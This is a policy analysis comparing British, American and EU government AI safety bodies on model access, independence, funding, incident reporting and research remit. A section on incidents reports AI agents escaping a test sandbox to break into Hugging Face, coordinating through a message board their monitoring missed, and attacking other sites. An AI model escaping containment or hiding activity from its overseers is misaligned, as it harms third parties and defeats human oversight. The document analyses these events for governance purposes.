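The center's parent agency, NIST, develops measurements and voluntary standards and does not regulate companies. Congress has never formally authorised the center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The narrower AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the center in law, but that alone would not let it inspect a model or stop a release. The June draft would also have established the center in law, using text from an older bipartisan bill under which the Commerce Secretary would appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

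The summary of the June draft places the center within the Commerce Department but doesn't specify whether it would stay in NIST. The draft gave the center a regulator's job, licensing auditors, alongside its voluntary work with developers. If a center inside NIST licensed auditors or, as under SAFE, limited the growth of AI capabilities, companies might become more guarded with all of NIST. Moving the center elsewhere in Commerce would protect NIST's reputation but separate the testers from the scientists who work on measurement.

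The July version of FRONTIER avoided the problem by giving the new powers to an Under Secretary, and its official summary doesn't mention the center. Senator Maria Cantwell proposes that NIST write the safety standards and that government and independent experts do the testing, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

Other proposals bypass both NIST and the center. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test the most powerful models as a condition of release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House considered a new watchdog modelled on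 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that polices American stockbrokers.

Competition between congressional committees may influence the choice. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and their leaders have discussed a special panel on AI. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. FRONTIER is before the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Kill Switch Act is before Homeland Security, and each committee has a reason to favour a regulator in a department it oversees.

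## What experience shows about access, independence and capacity

Much of the argument over powers rests on predictions. Supporters of voluntary testing expect developers to become guarded once testers can fine them, while critics expect developers under a voluntary system to stop cooperating when it suits them. Events since 2024 have tested some of these predictions and have also shown that a government can obstruct a safety body as effectively as a company can.

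### Who kept models from the British testers

In the spring of 2024, about six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that the UK institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although the companies had agreed to this. The House of Commons science committee thought this would undermine the institute's mission if it were true. It asked the government to name any developer that had refused and to publish the company's reasons, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The department in charge did not reply when the magazine asked whether the institute had tested all the promised models. In January 2026, Narayan was still declining to say which companies had given early access.

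This secrecy makes the voluntary system hard to judge. The institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, but the government has not said how many others it asked for and didn't get. If the law required access, a refusal would be more likely to become public, because the regulator would eventually have to fine the company or take it to court.

The disputes of 2026 are better documented, and the US government caused most of them. On June 12 the US Commerce Department banned anyone who was not an American national from using the newest versions of Mythos and Fable. The ban applied even to allied countries' cyber defenders, and Anthropic suspended access in response. Four days later a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations to see both models before release, according to Hansard. Commerce lifted the ban less than three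 weeks after imposing it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

On September 1 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. This was the first time the company had excluded the British testers from a pre-release evaluation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The decision initially seemed to be Anthropic's own, and British officials suspected that American technology firms were becoming more protectionist. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

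The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that a senior American official defended it by saying "they're American companies". Anthropic appears to have been following the request when it withheld Mythos 5.1, though the company hasn't confirmed that. Some British testing continued. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told MPs that his staff had examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

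Britain regained its access by lobbying. On October 12 Narayan announced that the institute could again test leading models before release, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that Gemini 4 Argon was among the models it was testing. But he told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

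### Would a legal right to access have helped?

The AI Office probably could not have used its power to demand access to models to obtain Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic launched the model a month after the Office gained that power, and de Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model at the time. That rules out both the AI Office and the UK institute. Anthropic was supplying Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, so the model was probably not on the EU market, and the Commission would have struggled to argue that its powers applied.

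A British law could go further than the EU's and make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. If the White House then asked an American developer to hold a model back, the developer would have to postpone its British launch or defy its own government, and most would probably postpone. The law would keep the untested model off the British market, but the institute still wouldn't have seen it, and attackers abroad could still use it against British hospitals.

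Legal powers should be more useful when a company is reluctant and no foreign government is involved. The EU's experience before August 2026 partly supports this. Although Britain's institute had no powers, it was testing Anthropic's models while the Commission was still asking for access. OpenAI had offered to let the Commission examine its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, and The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* took the offer as a sign of how much European regulators depended on companies volunteering.

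Anthropic was slower to give access. By July 23 it had let the EU's cybersecurity agency analyse Mythos, but it was still negotiating with the Commission over how to test the model without endangering essential infrastructure or giving Anthropic sensitive information, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesman had already warned that the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began.

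Supporters of the voluntary model can fairly point out that a skilled institute with no powers gained access first. But the Commission's powers were not yet in force, so the comparison doesn't show that powers discourage companies from giving access.

### The US center's year

The US center had voluntary agreements with the same companies and a friendly home government to negotiate for it, but its troubles in 2026 came from that government. In April the administration appointed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, to lead the center, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since also served as the center's acting director.

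In June officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. The order, signed on June 2, assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to measure models' hacking abilities in a classified process. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought this gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

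There is a serious argument for keeping such results secret. The officials worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons, and a report that identifies the best model for breaking into a network may help an attacker as much as a defender. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, accepted the need for security but asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible. He argued that its reports had helped other researchers and warned businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models.

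Despite the halt, the center and the UK institute published a joint assessment in July of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Fear of helping hackers doesn't easily explain why the center published that finding and held back others, although Britain's involvement may have made a difference. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that the center had also stopped publishing what it found about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had told the center in its AI plan to study these and to publish its findings where appropriate.

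The center also had little influence on the government's biggest decisions about AI that year. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the June ban, and Fall received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer describes the ban as the result of a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and his former AI adviser, David Sacks. The center had only a small role in the administration's decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

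If the law had required Commerce to obtain the center's assessment before restricting a model, and to explain any disagreement with it, officials would have found the center harder to ignore. A legal role like this could help a body that can't give orders to companies. But neither this role nor a power to fine developers or block their models would have kept Burns in his job, and whoever can dismiss the director can also influence how the director uses such a power.

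A statute could offer more protection by fixing the director's term and requiring the center to publish its findings, with a classified annex where necessary. The publication requirement would be easier to write than the fixed term, because the US Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal.

### Closeness to the president

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to two officials there, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. A White House official told the news site The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary, Reuters reports. A Commerce official said Lutnick had already invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier.

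Critics fear that officials there could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry disliked. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports the counterargument that moving closer to the president could make the center more prominent and bring it more money. The center's experience in June supports this. It was inside a measurement agency while people with direct access to the president decided what would happen to Mythos. Testers working alongside those people might at least have been present for the decision.

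Britain's experience supports this too. The UK institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July, its vice-chair advises the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, and Burnham read its letter to MPs in November. It has gained influence and money and can still publish. But it is less close to Parliament than to the government. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to his committee's request to meet, and had then suggested a date when MPs would be away.

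In the American case, Cairncross was among the officials who told the center to stop publishing, so its staff would be moving closer to someone who had already restricted their work. The promised money had not arrived by the end of November, and the center's allocation was still about $10 million a year. The arrangement may give the president better technical advice, but the public can't rely on that advice if the center publishes little of what it finds.

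### Six times or eight times the budget

Transformer reported in July that the UK institute had almost six times the funding of the US center. AP (2026) reported that the institute's budget was about eight times the center's. The two estimates differ mainly in what they count as US funding.

AP counted only the $10 million that Congress provides each year. Transformer also counted half of a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising government technology, because the center is spending the loan over two years. That brings the total for this year to $15 million. The £66 million a year that the UK institute advertises is worth about $89 million at $1.35 to the pound, which gives:

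- $89 million ÷ $15 million = 5.9
- $89 million ÷ $10 million = 8.9

The second result is closer to nine than eight, so AP probably used a slightly lower figure for the British budget or a different exchange rate. The figure of six better reflects what the two bodies can spend this year, while eight or nine better reflects what their governments have committed for the longer term.

The center can also draw on colleagues elsewhere in NIST. In a joint letter to Congress, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that lawmakers had given NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, including the center's $10 million (ARI, 2026). A bill to establish the center in law would raise its funding to $20 million, far less than the $100 million a year in the June draft of the Great American AI Act.

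The gap may soon widen. In October the British government announced an extra £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a separate laboratory to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article doesn't give a period for the £120 million, but the sum is nearly twice the annual funding the institute advertises.

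| Body | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | About 250 in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical |
| US center | $10 million a year from Congress; about $15 million in 2026 with the loan | Less than a third of the UK institute's, as of July 2026 |
| AI Office | €46.5 million, as reported in 2025 | More than 125 in 2025; 36 in the evaluation unit in July 2026, with 38 more people joining the office |

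The UK institute had just over 30 staff in London in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, and about 250 in August 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees, but that figure may cover only technical staff.

These differences in resources seem to affect what the testers find. The safety information that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic for Mythos and Fable, lists several weaknesses found by the UK institute but none found by the US center. Neither body has legal powers, so the difference more likely comes from money and staff. But companies choose what to include in these documents, and the US center may have passed on findings in classified form. It found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, so a small budget hasn't stopped it from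 doing good work.

### The AI Office's shortage of people

The AI Office has the opposite problem, with strong powers and few people to use them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before those powers took effect. About ten companies received the Commission's first safety questions, so the unit has three or four people for each. They have to read the replies, build tests and examine the models. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU was adding 38 people to the office to monitor AI companies.

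Even with the new staff, the office will have far fewer people than some observers think it needs. A report by Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units.

Pay, slow hiring and nationality rules are more obvious reasons for the office's staff shortage than its role as a regulator, which supporters of a voluntary institute expect to put scientists off. Recently advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, although staff pay little tax, while technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission also tries to balance nationalities. The UK institute can pay more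 than usual civil service rates and hire people from nearly any country for many technical jobs.

The AI Office's safety unit recruited a researcher from the UK institute, and at least two people had moved the other way by autumn 2025. If Britain created a regulator with the UK institute's pay and freedom to hire abroad, it might avoid most of the EU's difficulties. Nobody has tried that combination, so the idea that enforcement work deters recruits remains a guess.

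### What each design could have done about Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Most proposals concentrate on what a company may release, but this incident happened during testing, so a power to block a launch would not have prevented it. A regulator would have needed a say in how OpenAI contained its models during the test.

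The table compares what each design could have required if it had been fully in force, except for the EU row, which uses the actual dates.

| Design | Before the intrusion | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary institute | It could ask about containment and offer advice, but OpenAI could decline | It could ask for an explanation and access to the models, but OpenAI could decline |
| British regulator advised by the institute | It could demand independent checks on containment and pause high-risk testing | It could require an incident report and suspend a service in Britain |
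| EU AI Office | It could not enforce anything until August 2, and its authority over unreleased models is disputed | From August 2 it could demand information and fine OpenAI for misleading answers |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A licensed auditor would judge whether OpenAI's safety plan was good enough | OpenAI would report a serious safety incident within 72 hours; Commerce could suspend a model only over an imminent catastrophic risk |
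| SAFE draft | Government evaluators would test a model before OpenAI used it internally | OpenAI would be liable for its model's unintended actions against others |

The British regulator's formal powers look strong, but it might be unable to enforce an order to pause OpenAI's tests unless the company ran them in Britain. It would have more leverage after the tests, over the services OpenAI sells to British customers.

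The SAFE draft comes closest to preventing this sort of accident. But its evaluators would also want to know how well the model could hack, so they might run the same kind of test and face the same danger. They would make the test safer only if they were better than OpenAI's staff at containing the model, or had the authority to delay the test until somebody had checked the environment.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would probably not have applied because the intrusion, though serious, fell well short of the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk. The auditor might have found the weak containment beforehand if it had examined the test environment as well as the written plan.

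No British rule required OpenAI to tell the UK institute anything. On September 4 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan which reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October the US government's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to bdnews24's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

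### How the AI Office found out

Accounts differ on how the AI Office learned about the intrusion. In Stan's article, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, says the office found out from a company's public blog post. On July 23, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received a notification from OpenAI.

That still left open whether the notification came before or after the blog post. On July 31 a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official didn't say how long before. The better-supported account is therefore that OpenAI told the Commission first, at a time when the Commission could not yet fine it for keeping quiet.

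Whether OpenAI had to tell the Commission is much less clear. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents", but its definition was written for AI systems used in particular products. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the only part of the definition that might apply is "serious harm to property", which seems to mean damage to physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds a court.

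A second difficulty is that OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Herbosch disagrees, because OpenAI publicly released another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, on July 9, during the incident. The Act covers incidents that a model leads to "directly or indirectly", so he thinks Sol's involvement could have obliged OpenAI to report on both models.

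Herbosch has the better argument about this incident, but only because a released model happened to take part. OpenAI would have had a strong case for saying nothing if the incident had involved only internal models. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers were already debating in September whether the EU should update the Act to cover models still in testing. The Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty by October, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

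OpenAI's handling of other incidents suggests that the unclear rule matters in practice. It filed a formal report after its agents took over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But a Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that it filed none after its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported a third case, in which a model broke into an Australian government health website.

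Clearer law would help here more than a larger budget or a more independent office. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) found a similar weakness in California's reporting law, which requires a developer that loses control of a model to report it only if somebody is injured or killed. LawAI wants developers to report certain events even if they cause no harm, including when a model gets round its developer's controls or carries out a cyber-attack on its own.

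The rules could also make reporting less risky for companies. Herbosch suggests borrowing from aviation, where people who report incidents can be protected from sanctions. This protection would have to exclude reckless conduct, or a company could escape a penalty just by reporting the incident.

A duty to report incidents is of little use until somebody notices them. Küsters writes that OpenAI's monitoring missed the message board its agents had been using to coordinate, and that the company discovered it only about two months later, because of an unrelated outage. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, found the agents on the German wiki. The AI Office could demand a company's records and search them for similar behaviour, but its 36 evaluators could hardly do that routinely for ten companies.

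## Whether the research remit should cover society as well as security

A government AI safety body can't study everything AI does to people, whether it has 36 evaluators or 250 staff. If its testers spend a month checking whether a model can break into a bank's systems, they have less time to study how the model affects a lonely teenager who talks to it every night. Somebody has to decide which questions the body may study and which come first. People usually disagree about whether the body's remit should include effects on society as well as threats to security.

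### How a remit gets set

A safety body's founding document sets out its remit but soon goes out of date, because the government can revise the remit with a written statement or a press release, as Britain and the United States have both done. A legislature can put the list of research topics into statute, which makes the list harder to change whether or not it is a good one.

Money matters too. A government that pays for simulated computer networks but not for surveys has narrowed the remit without announcing anything.

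Within these limits, the body makes many of the choices itself. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, explains that the British institute picks topics by considering whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced models make it worse, and whether a government research body is best placed to deal with it. These criteria leave a lot to judgement, since "severe and widespread" harm could include a slow rise in loneliness as well as a pandemic.

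Grants let a body pay outsiders to study what its own staff don't. In April 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced grants of up to £200,000 each for 20 projects on protecting systems such as financial markets, healthcare and transport from AI-related failures.

Developers also have a say, because under a voluntary system they choose what to share. Microsoft, for example, has agreements with both the British and American bodies. The British agreement includes research on how chatbots treat users in sensitive contexts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*. Microsoft describes the American one in terms of safety, security and robustness.

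### The British institute before and after its change of name

In November 2023 the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* listed four subjects for the new institute to test: misuse, the security of AI systems, loss of control, and "societal impacts". Societal impacts included psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased answers, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination. The government expected the institute to do some of this work after a model's release, using data on how people used the model and reports of what had gone wrong.

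The AI Safety Institute acted on the instruction. In February 2024 it announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead its work on societal impacts. That November, Ilott and Leung still listed effects on society as one of the five subjects of the institute's tests.

The institute changed its name on February 14, 2025. Ten days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), said in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected the priorities the institute had "always focussed on", which were serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", issues his department dealt with elsewhere.

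The word "always" is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed biased answers and systemic discrimination among the things to test. Kyle may also have had reasons he didn't give. Three days before the renaming, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. It is reasonable to suspect that ministers also wanted to please the new US administration, though nothing in the statement confirms this.

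Kyle's wording left room for the institute to measure bias. It could, for example, give a model 1,000 pairs of CVs that were identical except for the names and count how often the model preferred one group. A court or an equality regulator could then decide whether the difference was unlawful. But the subject disappeared from the institute's plans. The agenda it published less than three months later has two sections on society, and neither mentions bias or discrimination.

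Those two sections also show that the institute kept studying society after it changed its name. One describes a new activity for 2025, called Societal Resilience, which tracks how businesses and individuals use AI and what large-scale risks follow. The other, Human Influence, covers persuasion, deception and emotional bonds with chatbots. When it was renamed, the institute also added a team on criminal misuse that works with the Home Office.

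The table compares what three of the institute's main documents include.

| Topic | Founding paper, November 2023 | Research agenda, May 2025 | Trends report, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emotional reliance on chatbots | Only as "psychological impacts" | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Not in the sections on society | Not in the section on society |
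| Effects on critical services | Not among the testing priorities | Yes | Yes, mainly finance |
| Jobs | Not among the testing priorities | As a threat to economic stability | No |

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute says it looks at social effects closely tied to what models can do, and leaves aside "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". This is a sensible way to use people who understand models, but it also means the institute is least likely to study effects that are hard to trace to a particular capability, even large ones.

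### What the institute has learned about people and chatbots

The institute's research on emotional reliance examines effects that ordinary model testing would miss. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at the institute, studied what happens when people talk for weeks to a chatbot that tries to befriend them. They made five versions of an open model from Meta by adjusting its internal activity. The coldest was formal and avoided personal talk, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship.

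The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and came back a month later, which let the researchers separate the effects of repeated use from the effects of a single chat. The researchers also varied whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

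In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People who used the friendly versions were about 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month. They also came to feel less understood by the chatbot. Moderately friendly versions produced the most attachment. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to mental or social health.

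The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. The outcomes are also self-reported. Even so, a company choosing between these versions after one conversation would have picked the friendlier ones, and Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on this kind of short-term preference.

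In the same survey sample, 33% of people had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. The AI Security Institute also monitored a large online forum for users of AI companions during a service outage. Posts rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly number, and many users described anxiety, depression or restlessness.

The largest body of work is on persuasion. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* describes three experiments with more than 76,000 participants, 19 models and over 700 political issues. Gausen (2025) reports in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that the institute's studies of influence have had nearly 100,000 participants.

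A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who are good at persuading, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

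The AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control chat, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary members of the public and 8.3 for 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to research them, and they could win up to £1,000. Coaching them against the same AI brought no statistically significant improvement.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the coached debaters tied with it. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers who also used text.

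This doesn't mean chatbots are already distorting elections. The AI Security Institute estimates that 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 vote. In its trials, people who researched political questions with AI ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet. But those people were looking for information, and nobody had set the model up to persuade them. The institute also found that training or prompting a model to persuade tends to make it less accurate.

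The institute's work on critical services is less developed. It classified more than 1,000 published tools that connect AI agents to financial services, and found that new ones increasingly let agents move money or trade rather than only read data. It is also working with the research organisation RAND on a way to monitor dependence on AI in energy and water, with some analysis of food and telecoms, according to RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*.

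Security appears to have taken priority over society during 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a June 8 post about whether chatbots admit to being AI when users ask. None of the 18 posts between then and October 26 has a title about society, and most concern hacking, biology, or the behaviour of AI agents. This is weak evidence that the remit changed, since the RAND project continues and several models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. But it does show that urgent work can easily displace a topic that is still on the agenda.

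### The American and European remits

The US center began under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the center in June 2025, he complained that censorship and regulation had been carried out under the guise of national security and promised that they would no longer hold back innovators. That renaming announced a change of policy, while the second, in September 2026, only followed the President's order on what to call AI. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's main page on AI, had its new title by the next day.

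The administration's plan for AI, published in July 2025, recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risk. The plan also had the center look for propaganda in Chinese models, so it still called for research on political bias, but in China's models.

Congress had considered writing a limit of this kind into law. The Future of Life Institute's *US AI Safety Institute codification (FAIIA vs. AIARA)* (2024) compares two bills that would have given the center a statutory basis. A Senate committee had amended one of them, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, to require the President to forbid federal agencies from promoting certain ideas, including the idea that AI should be designed equitably.

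The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that works on risks from advanced technology, objected that the restriction was too broad. It could have discouraged research into political bias in leading models, which conservatives also complain about, and into whether AI systems comply with existing discrimination law. The group still wanted the center written into law, so that researchers could start long projects without worrying that a new president would cancel them.

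Neither bill passed, but the amendment shows the risk in that plan. A statute can protect a five-year study from a hostile commerce secretary, but it can also prohibit the study until Congress changes the law.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, to include harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The Code of Practice names four risks that its signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to fundamental rights and public mental health, but they have more room to conclude that one of these doesn't apply to their model.

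The Commission couldn't remove fundamental rights from the definition with a press release, the way a British or American minister could remove a topic from a research list. But it could still neglect them, because the AI Office has a few dozen evaluators to supervise about ten companies and will probably examine the four named risks first.

### Why a narrow remit appeals

People who want the institutes to concentrate on security first point to the shortage of experts, since few people can judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus. Managers' time and access to unreleased models are also limited, so using either for other research leaves less for security.

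The people who run trials on loneliness are mostly psychologists, so dismissing them would not give the institute any virologists or hackers. This weakens the argument that social research takes resources from security work. Dismissing them would still save some money, management time and goodwill from developers, which may be worth having when a company offers a model for only ten days.

A better argument for limiting the remit to security is that only a government can do some of that work. The UK government pointed out in 2023 that national security tests require very sensitive knowledge, so companies and universities can't run them properly. At least some social research can be done outside government. The trial of friendly chatbots used a model that anybody can download, and three of the eight researchers who wrote the persuasion paper were based entirely at universities. The Oxford Internet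 Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (July 2026) reported its own analysis of the same trend. If the government stopped paying for such work, some of it would continue, but nobody outside government could take over the tests on pathogens.

The third argument is that a narrower remit protects the institute politically. Rival parties agree that AI shouldn't help terrorists make weapons, but they disagree about what makes a chatbot's answer on immigration biased. If the institute published a ranking of models by political bias, it would make enemies whichever model came last, and a new government might close it. On this view, Kyle helped the institute by removing the topics most likely to get it into trouble and leaving the rest alone.

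Britain's experience fits this account fairly well. After the renaming, the institute kept studying persuasion and emotional reliance, and the government later gave it more money. America's experience doesn't fit, because the center's focus on national security didn't save its director's job or its freedom to publish. A narrow remit may help a body avoid some disputes over culture and politics, but it won't protect a body whose security findings are inconvenient.

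### Why security is not enough

The AI Security Institute has itself made many of the arguments for including society in the remit. In *Navigating the uncharted* (summer 2025), its Societal Resilience team argues that the greatest risks from a new technology usually come from how people adopt it, and rarely from the technology alone. The team chose four priorities: overreliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets. It also wanted to monitor jobs, education, healthcare and justice.

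Suppose a water company uses an AI model to schedule its pumps. The model passes every security test, and for three years it schedules them better than the staff did. The engineers who knew how to run the network by hand retire, and nobody replaces them. Then the supplier has an outage during a heatwave, and nobody left at the company knows how to run the network without the model. No test of the model before release would have revealed this problem, because it came from the company's loss of skills.

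RAND Europe describes how loss of skills and dependence on a few suppliers can build up gradually and may be hard to notice until something fails. There is no widely adopted method for monitoring these risks. Hacking is different because its victims complain and an agency has the job of responding.

The gap in knowledge extends beyond infrastructure. The second International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, covers effects on jobs, human autonomy and the environment as well as malicious use. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the report found only limited systematic data on how common and serious the harms are for the vast majority of risks. The British institute has provided the report's secretariat, but summarising existing research doesn't help much with questions nobody has studied.

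Research on society and research on security also overlap. Hackenburg and colleagues list covert influence campaigns and scams among the possible uses of persuasive AI, and add that a model with bad aims might win over the people auditing it. A body limited to security would therefore still have to study persuasion. The disagreement is over harms that can occur without an enemy or an uncontrolled model, such as discrimination, loneliness, the loss of skills and unemployment.

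These are also the harms that ministers can most easily remove from the research agenda. Britain dropped bias after one statement, and the American administration turned against research on misinformation and equity within months of taking office. The British founding paper had listed the topics, as supporters of a broad remit recommend, but ministers had written the paper and could replace it. A written remit therefore protects a topic only while the document stays in force. If the worry is political interference, the remedy is to let someone other than the minister choose some of the topics, or at least to make the minister explain to Parliament why one was dropped.

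### Can other departments take the remaining topics?

Kyle responded to the case for a broad remit by saying that other parts of government can take on topics the institute drops. This is fair in principle. The government already divides security work between bodies in this way. In October 2026 the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre that will work with the police and cyber agencies, according to the Gibraltar Chronicle's *MI5 chief says ‘true whole-of-society effort’ needed to counter terror threats*. Research on jobs and growth has gone to a separate AI Economics Institute.

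The answer works only if the new owner has money for research, people who understand the models, access to them, and a reason to keep going when ministers lose interest.

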